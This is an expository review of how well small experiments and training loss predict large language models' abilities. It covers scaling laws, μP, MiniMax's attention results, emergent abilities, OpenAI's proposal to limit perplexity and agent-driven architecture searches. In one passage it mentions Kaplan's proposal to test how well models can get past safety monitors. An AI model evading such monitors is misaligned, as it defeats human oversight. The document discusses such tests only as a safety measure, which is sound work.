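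The best of their designs adds new layers during training instead of reusing old ones. To reach the same loss, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute at 10^20 operations and 1.8 times as much at 12 times that budget. The second figure comes from a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. Chen and colleagues project that this ratio will reach 2.7 at 10^25 operations, but that budget is more than 8,000 times the largest they tested.

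Most changes to the transformer have not had this effect. In small ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and that the savings from only one depended on scale. Rankings based on small models should be fairly reliable for such changes, but they are less reliable when a new design processes information very differently. For example, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measured how well image models match activity in the brain. CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by biology, did well after very little training. Vision transformers started far behind but could overtake it with enough training.

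### Tuning, and a rule from theory

Small models take little compute to train but are hard to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of hyperparameters and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not fit a usable scaling law. With 64 they could see a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. A new architecture can therefore look bad in a small test just because nobody has found the right settings for it. The tests are still practical, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

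The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a particular problem because its best value changes with the width of the layers, but theory can help. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is the width. Suppose the inputs have a size of about 1 and a training step moves every weight by the learning rate η, in whichever direction helps. (Adam, a common training method, does roughly this.) All n movements push the neuron's total the same way, so the total changes by about n·η. With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.004, the change is about 1. With a width of 4,096, the same learning rate would change the total by about 16, which could make training fail. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to about 1.

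The random starting weights need a different rule because they partly cancel out. A sum of n random terms grows only as √n, so the weights should start at a size proportional to 1/√n. These rules and a separate adjustment for the last layer make up maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and Hu proposed in 2021. Like the neural tangent kernel, μP comes from the study of infinitely wide networks, but under μP the network still learns features. An engineer can search for the best learning rate on a narrow model and use μP to calculate the rate for a wide one.

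*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites tests of μP on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. The proofs cover much less, since *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) deals with linear networks and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes the general case as an open question. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), μP works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

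A new architecture may also need a new version of the rule. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that the best learning rate did not carry over between sizes of nGPT, a transformer that normalizes its internal vectors. The paper worked out a different parametrization for nGPT that made the transfer almost perfect. It also notes that experts disagree about whether the learning rate carries over to deeper models.

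μP says how the learning rate should change with width, and little else. Engineers still have to find the best rate for the narrow model by trial, and the rule gives neither the loss nor the scaling exponent, so it cannot rank two architectures. But it makes extrapolation more reliable, because a wide model with a badly chosen learning rate would fall off the curve. Marin used a related rule in the Delphi series, with a correction for longer training, so theory probably deserves some credit for the accuracy of that forecast.

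### Small artificial tasks

Researchers can also compare architectures with little compute by training them on artificial tasks instead of language. A tiny language model uses most of its capacity on common words and may show no sign of a rarer ability, but an artificial task can require that ability in every example, as the cup-swapping tests do.

*CogScale* (2026) offers a set of such tasks for models with 1,000 to 100,000 parameters, meant as a sanity check before anyone spends thousands of hours of chip time on a new design. Even within this range, the ranking of architectures can change with size. Echo state networks, which are recurrent networks that keep their random internal weights and train only the output, could beat transformers and Mamba at 1,000 parameters, but transformers and Mamba performed very well at 10,000.

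Failing a task like this is more informative than passing it. If a design cannot recall an item from a short list after careful tuning, it will probably have trouble with long documents too. But a design that passes does not necessarily make a better language model, as Merrill and colleagues found when they tested negative eigenvalues.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax has given the fullest account of a design that looked good when small and disappointed when large. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a cheaper recurrent layer. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes the layer's update as

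S_t = γ·S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so the whole memory fades at the same rate whatever the text contains. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Olmo Hybrid, can instead erase a particular item.

Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of MiniMax's later model, M2, recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether those tests would still be reliable at the next scale. Sun wrote that "you never really know what's going to happen until you scale up." For M2, which has 230 billion parameters, MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer.

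The company also tried sliding-window attention, in which most layers can look back only a limited distance. MiniMax (2026) reports these scores at the scale of M2:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word task, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word task, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |

All four comparisons use models of the same scale. The weakness appeared when the input got longer, so a laboratory that tested only on short texts could miss it even with a full-size model. MiniMax had also converted a model trained with full attention instead of training one with sliding windows from the start. Sun thinks the important attention patterns form early in training and that later training can hardly change them.

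Other developers have reached different conclusions about similar designs. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling curves to several mixtures of linear and full attention. The hybrids consistently had lower loss than full attention, and the developers chose seven linear layers to each full one for their larger model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding windows could match or beat full attention once the model could learn to give little or no attention to any token. Sun denies that the lack of this feature explains MiniMax's result. The blogger tscholak, in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), objected to readers who took MiniMax's account as proof that efficient attention was dead, which the company had not claimed. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax itself planned a new sparse attention mechanism for its next model, M3.

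MiniMax's experience is good evidence that small tests can miss an important weakness. It is weaker evidence that the small models showed no sign of the weakness, because MiniMax's first benchmarks were not designed to detect it. Sun adds that experiments on harder tasks need far more compute before a difference stands out from the noise, and that an experiment with last month's data mix might give the opposite result from one with today's.

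### How large the test has to be

Someone still has to build and test the new design, so small experiments don't refute premise 2 of the sceptics' argument, but they make the test much smaller. The largest model in Microsoft's comparison of expert layers used 2.6 billion parameters for each token, while the final model used 34.7 billion and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. If the test models were trained on 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, as is usual in the laboratory's architecture experiments, training the final model took roughly 800 to 1,500 times as much compute as training the largest test model.

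The most accurate long-range forecasts concern familiar designs. Marin's Delphi models are ordinary transformers, so there was good reason to expect a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues tested the forecast for their new designs at only eight times the fitted compute, compared with 300 times for Delphi. Merrill and colleagues' fits closely predicted Olmo Hybrid's loss, but not its advantage over a transformer at larger sizes. Forecasts of benchmark scores are even less accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors of just under 3 percentage points at up to 6.7 times the fitted compute.

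So researchers can often reject a poor design or estimate the loss of a familiar one without a full-scale trial. A full-scale trial is much harder to avoid when two designs perform similarly, or when the important difference appears only on long inputs or hard tasks. Laboratories rarely train large versions of designs that lost in small tests, so nobody knows how often such a design would have won at full scale. This also makes Josephson's case for large experiments difficult to assess.

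## From training loss to abilities

A laboratory that could predict a new design's loss exactly would still not know whether the model could follow five cups. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on this skill. A model that guesses gives the right cup a probability of 0.2, and a model that has learned the task gives it 0.95. Their losses on those tokens differ by ln(0.95/0.2), or about 1.56, but averaged over all the text the difference is only 0.000016. For a model with a loss of 2, the 0.2% error in Marin's forecast would be about 250 times as large. Removing that error would not solve the problem, because a model without the skill could reach the same loss by being very slightly better at spelling place names. To predict abilities from loss, a forecaster has to know how performance on each task changes as loss falls.

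### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and much larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance on such tasks is hard to extrapolate, because if ten small models all score zero, their scores don't show how large a model must be to succeed.

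Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
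|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The model's accuracy on each step, p, improves gradually, but its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises by 70 points as p goes from 90% to 99%. A metric that gave credit for each step would show no jump. At p = 70%, the model gets most steps right but completes fewer than one task in 1,000, so it would normally score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

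Success on individual steps is easier to extrapolate, but users want the finished task, so the forecaster has to convert the prediction back, which magnifies small errors. For a 20-step task, a forecast of 97% per step, give or take one point, becomes 54% for the whole task, with a range from 44% to 67%. The formula p^20, where p is the success rate per step, is also only approximate, because a model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

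Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregular jumps in performance but does not eliminate them. Du and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the metric gave partial credit. The 2023 reply probably explains many of the famous jumps, but a forecaster cannot assume that a smooth curve always exists.

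Performance on some tasks does not improve steadily as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) mentions inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, and U-shaped scaling, where performance falls before it rises. For example, a prompt can ask for a famous quotation with a different last word. A medium-sized model may be more likely than a small one to give the usual ending, because it has memorised the quotation more firmly, while a large model may follow the instruction. Someone who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would wrongly predict that the large one would do worse still.

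### How often task scores are predictable

Researchers usually predict a large model's score on a task in two stages. They first predict the model's loss, then convert it to a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to see how often the second stage works. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could also alter the trend completely.

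A task may still be predictable when a straight line doesn't fit its results, because another curve might. But the forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the large model's results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tries to avoid this choice by training a neural network to forecast performance without assuming a formula.

Abilities are hard to predict from training loss partly because task scores are noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between successive saved versions of the same model, especially when the model is small. Bits per byte usually gives a smoother trend. It measures how many bits a model would need to encode the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so it can show improvement before the model gets any answers right.

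*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used this method for mathematics, trivia and programming benchmarks on which small models score close to chance. For five easier benchmarks, it used average accuracy. In both cases, a model's score could be estimated from its loss on held-out text using a single curve, even though the models differed in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of training text.

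This is good evidence that loss predicts broad performance. It is compatible with the 39% figure because an average over several tasks can rise smoothly even if performance on some of them jumps or gets worse. The average is enough to predict whether the next model will be better overall, but not whether it will be able to find security flaws. Bits per byte is also limited because it depends on how well a model predicts one particular correct answer, so a model that solves the problem another way could get little credit.

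Training loss is less useful for predicting ability when the final task is far from the training data. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the pretraining loss of models trained on chemical data fell with more parameters, data or compute, but their performance on later tasks varied a great deal. Several alternative measures were also unreliable, and the paper suggests testing models during development on a small sample from the task of interest.

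A related idea has worked better for ordinary language models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced average loss with measures based on expert solutions to each task. For each of ten benchmarks, it fitted a curve to the first 80,000 training steps of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. Even on benchmarks where loss or compute gave the smallest error, the task-specific forecasts had comparable errors. However, a forecaster needs the expert solutions and has to know beforehand which tasks will matter.

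Forecasts for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often use even less information about the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human preferences, then convert it into a score. A forecast from a release date may be accurate while progress continues at its usual rate, but it cannot distinguish a good new architecture from a bad one released on the same day.

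### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Lourie and colleagues describe encouraging evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same pretraining data and loss have similar abilities, even when they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. If it holds for new designs, a forecaster can use the curve relating loss to task scores in existing transformers, and needs only the new model's loss to predict its scores. Otherwise, a curve fitted to transformers might be useless for other architectures.

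That comparison covered only transformers and Mamba, which can both solve only problems in TC⁰, so it doesn't show what happens when one architecture can express tasks that the other cannot. Such differences in expressivity had a large effect in Merrill and colleagues' small artificial tests. The correspondence could still hold on standard benchmarks if they rarely require the extra ability.

Standard benchmarks can also miss a difference that matters in use. For example, MiniMax's model with sliding windows did about as well as full attention on exams but worse on very long inputs. MiniMax did not report the two losses alongside the scores, so this isn't a direct counterexample to the correspondence between loss and abilities. Olmo Hybrid had a lower loss than Olmo 3 but scored lower on code after pretraining. However, Ai2 had also changed the data mix, and the correspondence requires the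 data to be the same.

That condition makes the rule much more useful for comparing models within one laboratory than across laboratories. An engineer can train two candidate designs on the same text, but rival companies have different data, so equal losses on a shared test would be weaker evidence that their models had equal abilities.

### What happens after pretraining

All these forecasts concern a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more probable. The pretraining loss is measured before this stage, so it does not reflect how much the model improves during it.

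In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 work on scaling laws, published figures that illustrate the problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the losses that OpenAI had released for its models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

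| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

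Developers can also change what a model does without retraining it. If a model can run code, it only has to turn a list of 1,000 swaps into a short program, and the computer will track the cups. Longer reasoning gives a model more steps to work through a problem. Neither change alters the pretraining loss, but both may make an architecture's limits matter less.

Researchers have begun to look for scaling laws for reasoning models too. OpenAI published two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition for o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to reason about each problem. Within each graph, every tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of percentage points, over a range of about a hundredfold. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for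 reasoning. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute typically raises a score on this kind of test from about 20% to 80%. At half the slope, the same gain from reinforcement learning would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute.

These lines cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. They are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, and each describes one benchmark and one model. A laboratory could use such a fit to plan a longer training run, but it would have to measure the slope again for a new architecture. Post-training can also reverse a comparison between designs. Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3 on mathematics before post-training, but scored half as high as Olmo 3 on the 2025 AIME afterwards.

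Forecasts based on loss alone would have been badly wrong in recent years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift over the same period from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning, which greatly improved reasoning and work such as software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

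The timing suggests, but does not prove, that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist reports in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025, possibly because the two companies began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. If so, someone forecasting from Anthropic's trend in early 2025 would have needed to know the company's training plans as well as its past scores.

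In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching change.

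METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, benchmark scores depend on both pretraining and this second ability, and OpenAI improved the two at different times. The curves may also be misleading. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

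*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but do not measure the distance between them. A rise from 140 to 145 on a capability index need not be the same improvement as a rise from 145 to 150, so a straight-line trend in the index is weak evidence that abilities are growing at a constant rate.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

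OpenAI had released its losses as part of a proposal for limiting AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 3 over a whole text means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step.

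Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it. The argument for this view starts with compression. A program can store text in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability 1/2 needs one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 needs ten. The better a model predicts, the shorter the compressed text, so loss measures how well the model has captured the regularities in its data.

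Perplexity also has practical advantages over benchmarks. Pachocki considers standard benchmarks open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). Lorica agrees that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss remains informative as models improve, whereas an exam stops being informative when they approach a perfect score.

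Pachocki proposed a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up.

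Losses from different laboratories are hard to compare directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity per token is only 2. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would solve this problem, but the results would still not be comparable if each laboratory used its own test data, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

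Kaplan welcomed the release of the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A laboratory can change its measured loss by rearranging the training or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

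The table above illustrates the first objection, since a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss shows roughly the least a model can do, not the most. Kaplan would instead combine a capability index taken after post-training, tests of how well models can get past safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

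Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had included other measurements from the start. The two also agree that laboratories should share data. They disagree about how much weight to give perplexity, which depends partly on whether a model with lower loss gains more from later reinforcement learning. If it does, the rapid fall in loss during 2026 could be an early warning of abilities that no benchmark has detected yet. A capability index would show those abilities only after developers had drawn them out.

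Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki's proposal does not depend on such a prediction, because a limit can require developers to stop at a given loss and test what the model can do.

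## How new architectures have been found

Patel and Lambert disagree about how fast AI research can go, but both describe it as trial and error, which can be random or informed. A researcher who picks changes at random may need thousands of trials to find a good one, while one who knows what is wrong with the current design may need only a few. To tell which kind of search produced today's architectures, it helps to look at what their inventors knew before the first training run, because explanations given afterwards can make any success look planned.

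### The transformer

Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces attention to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, joined a project on translating English into French. Translation networks then compressed the whole English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the French from that list. Bahdanau's team suspected that the list was the bottleneck. They let the network use every English word while it wrote, and translations of long sentences improved.

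"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, kept attention and removed the recurrent network around it. The paper gave two reasons that anyone could check without training a model. First, a recurrent network needs 50 successive steps to read a 50-word sentence, while an attention layer can process all the words at once, which suits parallel chips. Second, a signal from the first word passes through 50 updates to reach the last word in a recurrent network, while attention connects the two words directly. If each update kept 90% of the signal, only about half a percent would remain after 50 updates.

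The researchers settled one detail with a short calculation. Each relevance score is a sum of 64 products, so if the products have a typical size of 1 and random signs, the score has a typical size of √64, or 8. Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so a difference of 8 between two scores would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. The researchers therefore divided every score by 8. They settled other details by trial, such as how many attention operations each layer runs in parallel.

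These arguments gave good reason to expect a fast translation system that handled long sentences well, but not the wider abilities that Patel points to.

### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The original version is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁)·W₂

where x is the list of numbers for one token, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero. A gated layer computes two lists and multiplies them entry by entry:

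FFN(x) = (g(xW) ⊗ xV)·W₂

If xV contains 3 and 5 and the gate g(xW) contains 0 and 1, the product contains 0 and 5, so the gate blocks the first number and lets the second through.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared five choices of the function g with three ordinary layers. A gated layer has three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer reduced its width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. These were the losses on held-out text:

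| Layer | Gated | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the original) | No | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU | Yes | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

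Shazeer chose an idea with a good record, although people often quote this line as evidence that the field works blindly. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the success of gates back to the LSTM of 1997, and notes that Dauphin and colleagues had already put this kind of gate into convolutional networks. Shazeer moved the gate into a new place and varied one function, so eight designs were enough. The short runs, an eighth as long as the full ones, also ranked the five gated layers in the same order. An engineer could have picked the winner from the short runs without knowing why it won.

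The gain held up when *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested it. GEGLU lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.807 at the same size and amount of computation, while some other changes to the same function raised it. SwiGLU is now a standard component, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the theoretical reasons for the gain as poorly understood six years later, before proposing an explanation of its own.

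### Batch normalization and the charge of alchemy

Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, did come with an explanation. It rescales each neuron's input x using the average μ and the spread σ of that input over a batch of training examples:

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ

Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that when training changes a network's early layers, the inputs to the later layers shift, and the later layers have to readjust. They called this internal covariate shift and expected training to go faster without it. With their method, batch normalization, an image classifier needed one-fourteenth as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

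In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He gave batch normalization as one example, because nearly everyone used it and repeated an explanation of it that nobody had properly established. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, publicly objected that engineers usually build things before theorists understand them, as with the telescope. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for years, despite good results, because the theory was missing.

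In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods speed the field up and fix immediate problems, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help". Rahimi thought the problem was teaching. Experienced engineers had developed good intuitions by running many experiments, but they talked about entire models instead of small building blocks, so newcomers could not learn from them. Rahimi asked for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would pass these intuitions on.

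In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested batch normalization by adding random noise after the normalization step, so that the inputs to later layers shifted a great deal. The network still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalization, so reducing the shift cannot be the main benefit. They proposed instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, which allows larger steps.

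Ioffe and Szegedy correctly predicted faster training, but probably for the wrong reason. A design's success is only weak evidence for the theory that suggested it, and this applies to Olmo Hybrid too.

### From a theory of memory to Mamba

The state-space models began with mathematics. *HiPPO* (2020) considers a recurrent layer that can store only N numbers and derives which N numbers give the best summary of everything it has read. The answer is the coefficients of the polynomial that comes closest to the past inputs. With N = 1 the polynomial is a constant, and the best constant is the average, which the layer can update without storing the inputs themselves:

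c_t = c_(t−1) + (x_t − c_(t−1))/t

For the inputs 2, 4 and 9, the memory holds the running average, which is 2, then 3, then 5. A second number adds the trend, and further numbers add finer detail. The theory gives the exact table of multipliers for any N.

In the work that led to S4, researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits by reading them one pixel at a time, so it had to remember hundreds of steps. Its accuracy was 60% with a random table and 98% with the table from HiPPO. Of the cases in this history, this one comes closest to an ability produced by a calculation on paper.

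HiPPO theory did not produce a good language model. *Mamba* (2023) describes the earlier state-space models as principled but less effective on text. Their update rule was the same for every token, so they could not store a name while ignoring a comma. Mamba's designers made the update depend on the token, and tested the change on small artificial tasks such as copying some words from a list while skipping others. The theory had led researchers to a promising family of designs, but Mamba, the best-known of them, no longer needed the HiPPO calculation. With the new update rule, random starting values for the memory's decay rates worked about as well as values based on HiPPO.

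### Designing around a bottleneck

Beren Millidge's essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that these cases are typical. Millidge thinks the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever prevents a model from getting larger, whereas outsiders often imagine it as trying one tweak after another to lower the loss.

Without residual connections, a signal can grow or shrink drastically as it passes through many layers. If each of 100 layers multiplies its size by 1.1, the signal ends up about 14,000 times too large, and if each multiplies it by 0.9, almost nothing is left. A residual connection makes each layer add its output to a running total instead of replacing it, which mostly avoids both problems. Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. According to Millidge, the largest models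 without experts have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the largest with them have about 10 trillion.

Query-key normalization stops attention scores from growing too large. It has little effect on the loss of a small model, but Millidge considers it vital for stable training at large scale. Someone who tried random changes on small models and kept only those that lowered the loss would have discarded it.

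Millidge argues convincingly that researchers know where to look, but the essay mostly lists ideas that worked. The Performer was also designed to remove a known bottleneck, the amount of computation that attention requires, and it scaled badly in experiments by Tay and colleagues. Millidge acknowledges that nobody has found a way to remove attention's quadratic complexity without drawbacks, even though the problem is obvious to everyone. Millidge also grants that some research is guesswork and cites gated layers as the famous example.

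### Searches by machine

Computers have been able to test far more designs than people since about 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had a program train 12,800 small image networks, using up to 800 chips at a time. In such searches, people first chose the components that the program could combine. A similar search produced the Evolved Transformer. In the 2021 retest, it used less computation than the standard transformer but had a slightly worse loss, 1.890 compared with 1.865.

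Language models have made the search more open-ended because they can propose a mechanism in words and write the code for it. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a group of AI agents try to improve DeltaNet. The agents trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, which took about 10,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). Of these, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. About 150 were then tested at 340 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues counted 105 of them as better than the existing designs. Five were scaled up to 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours.

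All five designs still beat DeltaNet on average over 14 benchmarks, but only by 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points. The average gain was 0.77 points on the eight benchmarks that guided the search and 0.29 on six new ones. Differences this small are hard to interpret. For example, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the same comparison, mostly because of one set of yes-or-no questions, yet Merrill and colleagues had good reasons to prefer it for their own model.

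Xu and colleagues also report that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of trials. This is a poor measure of progress, because a hundred designs that each beat an old baseline by half a point are not worth much more than one such design.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) started from a stronger baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, and ran far fewer trials. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a written profile of a different scientific field, had 80 turns to propose a change. AI reviewers rejected some proposals before training, and the team trained and tested 63 designs with 150 million parameters each. By the usual estimate, the 63 runs together took only slightly more training compute than the later run of the winning design at 1.3 billion parameters.

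The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that supplies the same information whatever the model is looking for. The original memory then learns only what the new one fails to predict. Both designs had the same training compute at each size:

| Test | Baseline, 150M | New design, 150M | Baseline, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
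| Common-sense reasoning | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design was still ahead at the larger size, but the small test poorly predicted which tasks it would lead on. The design's lead in finding planted facts shrank from 4 points to less than half a point. In common-sense reasoning it went from slightly behind to almost 2 points ahead, partly because the baseline did unusually badly. The older Gated DeltaNet scored 53.73 in common-sense reasoning.

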